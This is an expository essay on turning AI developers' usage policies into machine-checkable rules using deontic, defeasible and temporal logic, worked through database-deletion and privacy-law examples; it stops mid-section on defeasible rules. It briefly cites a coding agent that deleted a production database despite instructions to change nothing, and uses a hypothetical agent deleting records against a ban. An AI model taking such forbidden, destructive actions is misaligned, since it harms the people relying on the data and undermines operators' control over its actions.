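# Turning AI usage policies into machine-checkable rules with deontic and defeasible logic

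## What usage policies say and what a machine check needs

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what people may do with its models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both revised theirs in the autumn of 2026. The rules are written in ordinary English. Since at least 1957, when the legal scholar Layman Allen argued for putting statutes into logical form, lawyers and computer scientists have explored translating written rules into a formal language so that a program can apply them to the facts of a case. Deontic logic, which deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and defeasible logic, which deals with rules that have exceptions, developed partly through this work. How far could the same method go in turning the published text of a usage policy into an automatic check on a deployed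 model?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from looking for or exploiting security flaws in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". A paragraph at the end of the same section exempts lawful security work if the user owns or operates the system, the owner has authorised the work, or it is part of an authorised bug bounty programme (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws). A programmer could encode this rule in a few minutes, but applying it can require facts that aren't in the request. If someone pastes in ten thousand lines of code and asks Claude to find the security holes, the code may not show who owns the system it runs on, and a program applying the rule would need another source for that information.

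### Whom the rules bind

A usage policy binds people and companies, not the model. Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products and calls them all users: individuals in the Claude apps, developers who build on its API (the interface other software uses to call the model), customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude.

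The rules are contractually binding. Anthropic's consumer terms include its usage policy, and its terms for schools incorporate the policy by reference. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business on a team or enterprise plan must tell its users that the policy applies to them. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also incorporated OpenAI's usage policies.

Usage policies bind customers by contract, so a provider and a customer can agree to change the restrictions. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) includes a procedure for granting specific partners case-by-case exceptions, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements still apply. A check that applied the public wording to every customer would therefore sometimes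 block what a customer's own agreement allows.

### Rules for people, checks on a model

Both developers also publish a separate document on how the model should behave, which in OpenAI's case is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", while the usage policies cover how people should use the API and ChatGPT. The Spec is structured like a set of rules. Every instruction has an authority level, and there is a small set of hard rules that users and developers cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can.

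In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) prefers good judgment to strict rules in most cases. It keeps firm rules for situations where errors are severe enough that predictability matters most, where individual judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Operators, the constitution's word for companies or individuals that build on Claude through the API, must accept Anthropic's usage policy. By accepting it, they take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. They may change Claude's default behaviour only in ways consistent with that policy.

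A usage policy governs what a person does, but a program can most directly stop the model's outputs and actions. Somebody therefore has to turn each rule on a user's conduct into a constraint on an output or an action, and the constraint often fits the rule poorly. For example, a list of likely flaws in a login page is the same text whether the reader runs the site or plans to attack it. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that the model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer.

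Other rules cover actions outside the model's output, so an output check can't test them. A landlord who ranks rental applications with Claude must tell the applicants that AI was involved, but may do so in a letter or on a web page that the model has no part in. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but the dishonesty occurs when a student hands in an essay as unaided work. Anthropic warns users that hitting a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. It also seems that an answer can pass every filter and still serve a forbidden use.

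One clause in the latest revision comes much closer to what a machine check needs. Anthropic now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This behavior happens within the conversation, where the model can respond to it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Claude may end extreme conversations in Claude.ai and Claude Code.

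### The two current texts

The current version of Anthropic's usage policy, which has three parts, took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, with new examples for the longer, more independent work Claude now does.

The Universal Usage Standards are prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. They fall under fifteen headings, including critical infrastructure, weapons, privacy, surveillance, fraud and sexually explicit content. Each heading has a list of forbidden uses, and a few end with a paragraph on what they do not prohibit.

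The High-risk Use Case Requirements are mostly obligations. They cover recommendations in eleven areas, such as medicine, credit, housing and employment, and six kinds of physical action by machines the model controls. A qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or becomes a decision. The individual concerned must also be told that AI produced the recommendation. For physical actions, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and any limits on things such as speed and force must be enforced by the equipment or by a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

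These requirements have exclusions, and some exclusions have limits. An insurer may pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law allows, because the decision wholly favours the claimant. A reduced payment does not wholly favour the claimant, so the duty of review applies. Statutes often have this kind of structure, and logicians designed defeasible rules to represent it.

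The last part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, is short. Its main rule is that a consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. The guidelines also make users responsible for what their agents do, including actions taken through tools and browsers.

OpenAI's text, in force since 20 November 2026, is shorter and flatter. Its prohibitions fall under five headings: protecting people, privacy, young people, people's power to make their own decisions, and the training of other models. Many entries are bare noun phrases, such as "real money gambling". Most of the conditions require human review or OpenAI's approval. National security uses need the company's review and approval, and automating high-stakes actions requires human review in areas that include education, insurance and migration. The section on training other models reads most like a statute. It lists forbidden kinds of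 help, applies the ban even to users who don't train the resulting model themselves, and expressly permits research, software development and model evaluation within those boundaries.

A bare phrase takes one line to encode, but it gives no guidance on whether a case falls under it. Anthropic's longer clauses take more work to encode, but many of them name a particular fact to look for.

Both texts also keep changing, so anyone who maintains a formal version would have to revisit it after each revision. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. In 2025 Anthropic rewrote its clause on law enforcement because the exceptions for back-office and analytical tools sometimes made it hard to understand which uses the clause permitted. This suggests that plain-English exceptions can confuse human readers, which is one argument for writing them more formally. In 2026 Anthropic moved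 its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section from the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

### How developers enforce the rules now

Enforcement starts with training. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic uses the constitution in training Claude, but neither company treats training as sufficient. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind revisions, it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

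Developers also apply safeguards to requests and answers while a model is in use. Anthropic blocks or limits certain outputs in real time. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* pages describe additional safety checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, which can delay an answer or keep content from appearing. Such filtering often uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as hateful and harmless.

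Providers can also act against accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations and may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI may also withdraw access, and users can appeal. Developers once had to submit their applications to OpenAI for human review and wait for approval. The company dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement two weeks later, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring.

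Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where users whose legitimate work triggers the real-time safeguards can apply for adjusted access. The company examines each applicant once, in advance, so part of the fact-finding happens outside the conversation. That check does not obviously settle whether the owner of a particular system agreed to a particular test.

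Neither company describes, anywhere in its policy, a program that derives a verdict from the clauses themselves.

### Norms, atoms, rules and exceptions

Such a program would need the clauses in a different form. Describing that form requires the term "norm", which means a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under some condition. The norm in the security clause, for example, is that nobody may probe a system for vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation.

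Suppose a user asks Claude to look for security holes in an online shop. To apply the norm, a programmer first breaks it into atoms, the basic conditions that are either true or false of a case: "the user is probing the shop's system", "the shop's owner gave authorisation". A rule connects atoms to a conclusion. An exception is a condition that keeps the rule from yielding its conclusion. With U for the user and S for the system, one possible encoding is:

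```
forbidden(U, S)  if  probes(U, S) and not exempt(U, S)
exempt(U, S)     if  lawful(U, S) and owns_or_operates(U, S)
exempt(U, S)     if  lawful(U, S) and authorised(U, S)
exempt(U, S)     if  lawful(U, S) and in_bounty_scope(U, S)
```

If the shop's own engineer requests lawful work, the exemption holds and the top rule yields no conclusion. A stranger's request is prohibited if none of the exemptions holds.

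The hard case is a user who gives no information about whether an exemption applies. The result then depends on how the program defines "not". In logic programming, the usual convention is that "not exempt" holds whenever the program fails to prove an exemption, so a penetration tester who forgot to mention the contract would get the same verdict as an attacker with no authorization. That may be an acceptable policy, but whoever writes the program ought to choose it deliberately, because Anthropic's clause leaves open who has the burden of proof.

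### What an automatic check needs

An automatic check needs four things:

- rules in a formal language;
- a way to establish the facts, that is, to decide from evidence whether each atom is true in the case at hand (the term for this is grounding);
- a procedure that draws conclusions from the rules and the facts;
- a point at which a program can block something or report it.

Computer security has long used a similar architecture. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), an IBM Research survey of policy enforcement in generative AI, describes its three components. An enforcement point intercepts each request, a decision point determines whether the request violates a policy, and an information point stores the policies so that an administrator can update them without changing the application.

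That description has no separate component for facts. This hardly matters for ordinary access control, because the request usually contains the facts needed for the decision, namely who is asking and for which file. But a request to find bugs in a system includes no comparable proof that the system's owner agreed.

The survey also sorts what people call "policy" into six kinds: regulation, such as data protection law; rules on content and behaviour; business rules, such as when a passenger may change a flight for free; traditional cybersecurity policies; system requirements, such as guaranteed service levels; and model specifications. Baracaldo then places each pairing of policy and mechanism on two scales. The policy's definition can be strict or fuzzy, and its enforcement can be hard (deterministic) or soft (dependent on a model that may err). A list of forbidden words is strict, and a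 program can enforce it deterministically. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy, and a trained classifier is about the best way to enforce it. A third dimension is where enforcement happens: in the model, in the prompts, at the tools or in memory.

Baracaldo mainly objects to strict rules with soft enforcement, where a developer only writes the rule into the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. The survey calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and its leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The hard alternative would have been an access control on the database. The advice to use hard mechanisms wherever the definition supports them seems right, and researchers have already built systems that turn policy documents into code and check an agent's tool calls (its requests to run outside programs) before they run.

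Usage policies resemble several of the six categories without fitting neatly into any of them. Their clauses on hateful behaviour resemble content rules, and their clauses on unauthorised access resemble cybersecurity policy. Overall, they look most like regulation, because they are legal texts addressed to people. Regulation is the only category Baracaldo sets aside, because somebody has to decompose it before a machine can enforce it directly. Finding out how much of a usage policy can be preserved in that decomposition requires checking each clause.

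### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) is the best-known early attempt to decompose a legal text in this way. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of the 1981 Act into rules of the form "A if B and C" and ran them in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act's commencement a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or settled there. The corresponding rule concludes that x acquires citizenship on date y if x was born in the UK, the birth was on date y, y is no earlier than commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on that date.

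Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it tries to show each condition in turn, using further rules, stored data or answers from the user. In the published session, the question is whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for Peter's place of birth, the father's name and the father's earlier status, then confirms that Peter was a citizen on that date. On request, it also displays the rule behind each question and the steps behind the answer. A user might well want the same kind of explanation when a safety filter blocks a request.

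The translation was done by trial and error. An early rule for section 1(1) concluded only that someone is a citizen. Section 1(3) turned out to depend on which section had conferred the citizenship and when, so the earlier rules had to be rewritten.

They handled exceptions with the pattern of the "exempt" rules above, treating failure to prove an exception as its absence. This worked well in most places but badly for abandoned infants. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its earlier conclusion, and the researchers found no provision in the Act for this.

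"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" leaves vague terms such as "good character" in its answers, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." An official can then decide whether Peter meets that condition, but a filter that has to pass or stop a request immediately needs an answer with no conditions left to judge.

The program met three of the four needs. It had the rules, the procedure and a way to get facts, but it had no actions to block. Its facts came mostly from the user, and under a usage policy, the person best placed to answer "did the owner authorise this?" is often the person the rule is meant to restrain.

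Sergot and colleagues had tested their program on a limited number of cases, and they disclaimed any attempt to simulate legal reasoning in general. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, also classes it as a proof of concept for parts of the Act. Sergot and colleagues chose this statute partly because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, free of case law. Usage policies are much less self-contained. Anthropic's, for example, forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations" in their jurisdiction, and encoding that rule in full would require encoding the law of every country where Claude is available.

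The Nationality Act mostly defines who counts as a citizen, whereas usage policies consist mainly of prohibitions and duties. The encoding of the security clause above follows the style of the 1986 encoding of the Act and treats "forbidden" as another label that may or may not apply to a case. The label has no logical connection to "permitted" or "obligatory". If a rule were added that obliges a hospital's security team to probe its own network, a program could derive that the same test is both obligatory and forbidden without detecting a conflict.

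## Obligations, permissions and breaches in logic

Deontic logic supplies the connection that the 1986 style of encoding lacks. It takes one operator as basic, O for "it is obligatory that", and defines prohibition (F) and permission (P) from it. With ¬ for "not":

```
F p   =   O ¬p       p is forbidden: not doing p is obligatory
P p   =   ¬O ¬p      p is permitted: not doing p is not obligatory
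```

In the hospital example, let p stand for "the security team probes the hospital's network". The special rule gives O p, and the general ban gives F p, which is another way of writing O ¬p. If we add the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, O p implies P p, which is the denial of F p, so the rules contradict each other. A program can find that contradiction and report it to whoever maintains the rules, but deciding which rule should prevail takes further machinery.

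### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started the modern subject in 1951. Its benchmark system is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents as ordinary propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") with three additions. The arrow means "if ... then":

```
K      O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
D      O p → ¬O ¬p
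NEC    if p is provable, then O p is provable
```

Under K, if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. D is the axiom from the hospital example, with P written in terms of O. NEC makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds strange, but most logicians treat it as a technical convenience.

The usual reading of O, P and F relies on possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of ways things could go. A world is acceptable relative to the actual world if everything obligatory in the actual world is done in it. O p is true if p holds in every acceptable world, P p if p holds in at least one, and F p if it holds in none. The logic assumes that at least one acceptable world exists. D is therefore true, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible.

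People break obligations, so the actual world need not be an acceptable one. This is why "obligatorily p" does not imply p, although "necessarily p" does in the logic of necessity. For example, Anthropic's rule that a consumer-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI still applies to a chatbot that is pretending to be human.

On this account every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so an act that the rules never mention is permitted. Lawyers would call that a weak permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines it as the failure to derive the opposite obligation. A strong permission needs a rule that grants it. OpenAI's policy grants one for research within the limits of its section on training other models, whereas a request for a cake recipe is permitted only because no clause forbids it. The operator P doesn't distinguish between the two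 kinds, which matters when a strong permission has to override a ban.

The axioms have some awkward consequences for anyone encoding a policy. If p logically guarantees q, then O p guarantees O q, because NEC makes "if p then q" obligatory and K then lets us derive O q from O p. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that an obligation to mail a letter therefore implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Similarly, a lender that must have a qualified person review a credit recommendation must also, under these axioms, have it reviewed or publish it online. The original duty still applies, so a program that checks for unmet duties would catch a lender that publishes without review. But a program that gave credit for each fulfilled duty would wrongly credit that lender for fulfilling the derived one.

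Permissions containing "or" cause more trouble in practice. Most people read "you may use the model for drafting or translation" as permitting each, but standard deontic logic doesn't support that inference. If it were added, a single permission would make everything permitted, because P p already implies P(p or q) for any q. An encoder should write such a clause as two separate permissions.

### Chisholm's paradox on a customer database

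Conditional duties cause a much more serious problem, which Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. Chisholm's example was about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. An equivalent case for a deployed model is a company that lets an AI agent manage its customer database under these rules:

- The agent ought not to delete a customer's record.
- If it does not delete the record, it ought not to send the customer a deletion notice.
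- If it deletes the record, it ought to send a deletion notice.

If the agent deletes a record, the situation involves no contradiction, and any employee could say that the customer should now get a notice. The duty to send it is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when somebody has broken another obligation. Such duties are common in law and ordinary life. For example, a borrower ought to return a library book on time, and ought to pay the fine if they don't.

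Let d stand for "the agent deletes the record" and n for "the agent sends a deletion notice". The first four lines below are the most direct translation of the rules and the fact, and the remaining lines follow from them.

```
1.  O ¬d               the agent ought not to delete
2.  O(¬d → ¬n)         it ought to be that if it does not delete,
                       it does not send a notice
3.  d → O n            if it deletes, it ought to send a notice
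4.  d                  it deletes
5.  O ¬d → O ¬n        from 2, by axiom K
6.  O ¬n               from 5 and 1
7.  O n                from 3 and 4
8.  ¬O ¬n              from 7, by axiom D
```

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker built this way could derive that every further tool call is both forbidden and permitted. The failure comes just after a breach, when the company most needs a sensible answer.

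The obvious fix, rewriting the conditionals so that they have the same form, removes the contradiction but creates other problems. If line 2 becomes ¬d → O ¬n, it follows from the fact that the agent deleted the record, because in classical logic an "if" with a false condition is automatically true. "If the agent does not delete, it ought to email the whole database to a competitor" would be true for the same reason. If line 3 instead becomes O(d → n), it follows from the ban on deletion alone, since no acceptable world contains a deletion, and so does O(d → ¬n). Worse, the only conclusion about the notice is now O ¬n, so an agent that has deleted the record ought not to send one.

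Another option is to drop axiom D and tolerate the clash. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few logicians do this. Without D, the rules still imply that the notice is both obligatory and forbidden, and in every system of this family, one such clash makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. The rules also imply O(¬d ∧ n), where ∧ means "and", so that the agent ought to both leave the record alone and tell the customer that it is gone. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity, and it also arises in some of the more sophisticated repairs.

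Distinguishing times helps with the deletion example, because the ban applies before the deletion and the duty to notify applies after it. It does not help when both duties concern the same act, as in James Forrester's 1984 example, in which one ought not to kill but, if one kills, one ought to kill gently. In database terms, the agent ought not to delete a record, but if it does, it ought to delete it recoverably. Because a recoverable deletion is still a deletion, an obligation to delete recoverably implies an obligation to delete, by the same step that produced the burnt letter, and this contradicts the ban.

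### Conditional obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports almost universal agreement that no combination of a one-place operator O and the ordinary "if" can express a contrary-to-duty obligation. A popular replacement is a two-place operator, O(q | p), read "given p, q is obligatory". *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses a language with this kind of operator, in which plain obligations can be defined from conditional ones and so need no separate operator.

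One common way to give the operator a meaning is to rank worlds from better to worse instead of merely dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. O(q | p) is then true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. For the database, a suitable ranking is:

```
best      record kept,      no notice
worse     record deleted,   notice sent
worst     record deleted,   no notice
```

A world with a false notice about a record that still exists can rank anywhere below the top. In the best world overall, the agent does not delete the record. The best world where it keeps the record has no notice, and the best world where it deletes the record has one. All three rules are true on this ranking, and they stay true when the agent deletes the record. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) likewise shows that Chisholm's four sentences can all be true together once both conditionals use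 a two-place operator.

So far this shows only that the rules are consistent. When a deletion occurs, a checker also has to derive "send the notice now" from "given a deletion, a notice is obligatory". Logicians call this step factual detachment, where O n follows from O(n | d) and the fact d. Deontic detachment starts instead from what ought to be the case, so that O ¬n follows from O(¬n | ¬d) and O ¬d. Both look reasonable, but a system that allows both without restriction can again derive the contradictory obligations O n and O ¬n. A conditional logic therefore has to limit at least one of the two steps.

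José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed an influential limit in 2002, under which a fact triggers an actual obligation only when that fact is fixed, given what the agents involved have decided to do. The duty to keep the record and send no notice survives as an ideal obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people could then escape a duty by deciding to break it. Someone who has decided to break a promise but could still keep it ought to keep it, not just apologize.

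That objection matters for AI agents because they often write out a plan before they act. If a checker treated a planned deletion as settled, it would derive a duty to send the notice while the record still existed, when the agent should instead be told not to delete it. The atom d should therefore mean that the deletion has happened, and the evidence for it should come from the database, not the agent's plan.

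*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) limits detachment differently, by requiring that any obligation a rule produces be consistent with the known facts. For example, a manager who does not review the budget ought not to submit it, but the duty to review it still holds if we set the facts aside. Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) draws on research into their approach and cites a collection of deontic logic written for the proof checker Lean.

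### An operator for making amends

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, put the ban and its fallback into a single norm. They write A ⊗ B for "A is obligatory, and if A fails, B is obligatory as its reparation". From "the agent ought not to delete" and "if it deletes, it ought to send a notice", their system derives one combined norm:

```
¬d ⊗ n
```

This resembles "do not delete, or send a notice", except that the order matters. A situation is ideal under the norm if the agent has not deleted the record, sub-ideal if it has deleted the record but sent the notice, and non-ideal if it has deleted the record without sending the notice. A third link in the chain could require the agent to alert a supervisor if it deletes the record and fails to notify the customer.

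The method determines what ought to happen next by finding the smallest additions to the known facts that make the situation at least sub-ideal. When the only known fact is the deletion, adding the notice does this, so the agent ought to send it. The rule against sending a notice applies only if the record still exists, and here it has been deleted. Because the system never combines that rule with the ban on deletion to derive an unconditional ban on notices, the clash between lines 6 and 8 cannot arise.

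*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives an example of the same kind of chain in a rule language with exceptions. A person ought to call an ambulance but has not, and this breach makes the next duty apply, which is to help in person. A competing rule forbids helping, but a stated priority puts the duty to help above it, so the program derives that the person ought to help.

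*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial fragment of violation logic translates into classical modal logic, the family that includes the standard deontic system. For that fragment, at least, the logic's operator seems to be mainly a convenient way of writing norms and to add little expressive power.

Using it forces the rule writer to make two decisions that English often leaves open. The first is whether an act triggers the duty in every case or only when it violates a rule. "If the agent deletes a record, it must send a notice" applies to every deletion, including one that the customer asked for. "If the agent deletes a record in breach of the ban, it must alert the security team" applies only to a violation. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) reserves the term "compensatory obligation" for duties that arise from a violation.

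The encoder also has to decide whether the follow-up compensates for the breach. The formula ¬d ⊗ n treats a deletion with a notice as acceptable, though less than ideal, and a customer who has lost ten years of invoices may disagree with that. If the company thinks the deletion remains a breach however promptly the agent reports it, the encoder should keep the duty to notify but not represent it as compensation. Governatori allows for norms that have the form of a compensation but don't legally make up for the violation.

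### Norms and ordinary software constraints

Programmers have many ways to specify that something must not happen. A database can refuse to store an order without a customer number, and a compiler can reject a program that adds a date to a name. Such constraints define the only states the system allows. If a forbidden state occurs anyway, something has malfunctioned, and the constraint doesn't specify what to do next.

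Norms differ from constraints in that, as Governatori puts it, "violations do not result in inconsistencies". The ban on deleting records still applies after the agent has deleted one, and the breach is a fact that other rules can use, for example to trigger a duty to notify, to restore the record or to shut the agent down. A company can turn this norm into a constraint by removing the agent's technical permission to delete anything. Whether it can do the same for another norm depends on whether a monitor can enforce that norm.

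Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, test how far constraints can go if a breach is allowed to switch them off. Answer set programming (ASP) is a descendant of Prolog in which a solver looks for all the possible worlds, or answer sets, that fit a program. A line beginning with `:-` is a denial, which rejects any world where everything after the sign holds. Besides Prolog's `not`, which holds when a proof fails, the language has a stronger negation: `-delete` means that the agent is known not to have deleted the record. Following their treatment of Chisholm's example, the database rules become:

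```
delete :- not -delete, not delete.
:- -delete, not -notice.
:- delete, not notice.
delete.
```

The first line is the ban. If nothing else in the program shows that the agent deleted the record, this line rejects every world except those where the agent is known not to have deleted it. If something else does, the line has no effect. The denials in the middle require the notice to match the deletion, and the last line records what happened. If the solver is free to make `notice` true or false, it finds no contradiction and a single world, in which the agent has deleted the record and sends the notice.

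The encoding is short, runs on an existing solver, and handles a breach that the programmer has anticipated. However, it does not record the breach. Gupta and colleagues describe the violated obligation as dropped, and in the encoding above the resulting world looks the same as one in which the deletion was allowed. A company that wants an incident report needs a record of the breach. One of their variants uses a separate atom, `ignore_obligation`, to switch the constraint off, and a developer could treat that atom as a breach flag.

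After a second breach, the solver returns nothing. If the agent deletes the record and is known not to have sent a notice, the denial in the third line rejects the only remaining world. The programmer has to give each duty a separate condition that switches it off, as Gupta and colleagues do in a longer example about a borrowed car, where illness excuses returning it late and an accident excuses not returning it at all.

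Their treatment of permission seems wrong for this purpose. It turns a permission to do p into a denial that rejects any world where p is known to be false. Taken literally, this would rule out a user who has permission to run a security scan but is known not to have run one. The encoding also doesn't rank its results. Without the last line, and with `delete` left open, it accepts both the world with no deletion and the world with a deletion and a notice, although the company prefers the first. Gupta and colleagues mention an alternative by Hatschka and others that uses soft constraints to rank worlds by priority.

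An older technique represents breaches explicitly. In the 1950s, Alan Anderson proposed defining "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if p fails, then s", where s originally stood for liability to a sanction and can also mean simply that somebody has violated a norm. If all norms share one s, it doesn't identify which norm somebody broke. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) recounts how later researchers gave each norm its own numbered violation marker and found that this was enough to deal with certain paradoxes and contrary-to-duty obligations. Engineers can also use these markers in logs, with entries such as "violation of norm 17".

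### Can temporal logic express norms?

If breaches are just marked states in a system's history, the standard tools for checking software may be enough. Many of these tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing runs, which are sequences of states over time. A typical formula is "always (if a request arrives, then eventually a reply)". Model checkers, which test whether every possible run of a system satisfies such a formula, are mature, and three of their inventors received the 2007 Turing Award. An agent's record of tool calls is also a run, so a usage policy written in LTL could draw on decades of work on these tools.

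Governatori argues that LTL might misrepresent norms, using a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden, except under a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

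Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for the court order and D for collecting medical information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds of information at once and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information makes up for collecting it but does not mean the company was ever permitted to collect it. The company therefore had no permission to collect medical information either, and it has broken the law. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

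The translation into LTL starts from a natural idea. A ban on A applies at every moment, so "A is forbidden" becomes "always ¬A". Permission is the absence of a ban, so "A is permitted" becomes "not always ¬A", which in LTL is the same as "eventually A". With ⊗ adapted to time, so that the compensation comes after the breach, Governatori's version of the Act is:

```
N1    ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
N2    C → eventually A
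N3    always ¬A → always ¬D
N4    eventually A → eventually D
```

The company's run satisfies all of them. N1 holds because the destruction follows the illegal collection, and N2 holds because there is never a court order. N3 holds at the start of the run because the company collected personal information, which makes N3's condition false. N4 holds because the company collected medical information too. By this test the company is compliant, but every lawyer Governatori asked said it was not.

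Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". N2 actually requires a company with a court order to collect the information at some point, and N3 stops restricting medical data as soon as somebody collects personal data illegally. They go back to the Act and write one formula for each possible verdict:

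```
fully compliant     always (C or (¬C and ¬A and ¬D))

weakly compliant    eventually (¬C and A)
                    and always ((¬C and A) → eventually B)
                    and always (¬C → ¬D)

violating           eventually (¬C and (D or (A and not eventually B)))
```

Every run gets exactly one of these verdicts. A run that is not violating contains no medical collection without a court order, and destruction follows every unauthorised collection of personal information. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains at least one unauthorised collection and fully compliant if it contains none. The company in Governatori's story collected medical information without a court order, so its run is violating, as the lawyers thought.

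Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can state which runs comply with this Act without paradox. Governatori had already conceded this, writing that the example defeats a particular formalisation and not LTL as such. But the Privacy Act example does show that a clause-by-clause translation, with "always" for obligation and "eventually" for permission, can classify illegal conduct as compliant. The problem comes from how permission is defined. If "permitted" means "true in some legal state", and a compensated breach leaves the world in a state that still counts as legal, then the breach itself comes out as permitted. Governatori notes that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that it affects any logic that defines permission this way.

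The reply's formulas also have a practical gap, which Alechina and colleagues acknowledge. "Eventually B" sets no deadline, so a program monitoring a live system could never report that the destruction is overdue, because it might still happen. A real rule would need a time limit. Alechina and colleagues add that B would be better as a condition on the whole run, requiring that nobody read the data until it is destroyed.

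The larger drawback is that a person had to do the legal reasoning before writing the formulas. The third section of the Act makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on whether collecting personal information is permitted, but no formula in the reply contains a permission. Somebody saw that, under the first section, only a court order grants that permission, and wrote C in its place. This is quick for an Act of three sections. But suppose Parliament adds the data subject's consent as another ground for collecting personal information. In a language with a permission operator, the encoder adds one rule, "if there is consent, A is permitted", and the permission to collect medical information follows from the existing rule. In the reply's formulas, C occurs six times, and the encoder has to reconsider each occurrence. A shared definition, such as "authorised = court order or consent",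 would reduce the editing to one line, but a person would still have to work out what belongs in it, which is most of the work in a long policy with exceptions to exceptions.

Governatori goes too far, though, in calling such after-the-fact encoding useless. He argues that if people first sort runs into legal and illegal and then derive the formulas from them, checking those runs can only confirm what they already decided. This is true of the runs they sorted. But Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the text of the Act, and the formulas can be used to classify millions of runs that nobody has looked at. That is worth having for a company whose agents make tool calls all day, even if a lawyer had to spend a week on the formulas.

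The company still depends on the lawyer's week of work. The formula for violations gives the same verdict whether someone collected medical data without authorisation or failed to destroy personal data, so a user who asks which section they broke needs a separate analysis. An auditor who wants to confirm that the formulas match the Act has to repeat the reasoning from the beginning, because the formulas don't record the steps from the sections to the verdicts.

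## Rules with exceptions

In defeasible deontic logic (DDL), the encoder writes each policy clause as a separate rule and states which rule prevails when two conflict. A program then works out how the rules interact in a given case. It can also list the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check them against the policy text clause by clause.

### Three kinds of rule and a ranking

The language has three kinds of rule, which Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, write with different arrows:

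```
A → B    strict        whenever A holds, B holds
A ⇒ B    defeasible    if A holds, B holds unless there is
                       evidence to the contrary
A ⇝ B    defeater      if A holds, it can block the conclusion ¬B,
                       but it does not establish B
```

Strict rules suit definitions. For example, Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", so a lower age in local law makes no difference. Most duties call for defeasible rules, and defeaters are rarer. In an example from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, a defeater frees premium customers who place special orders from a seven-day payment deadline without imposing another duty in its place.

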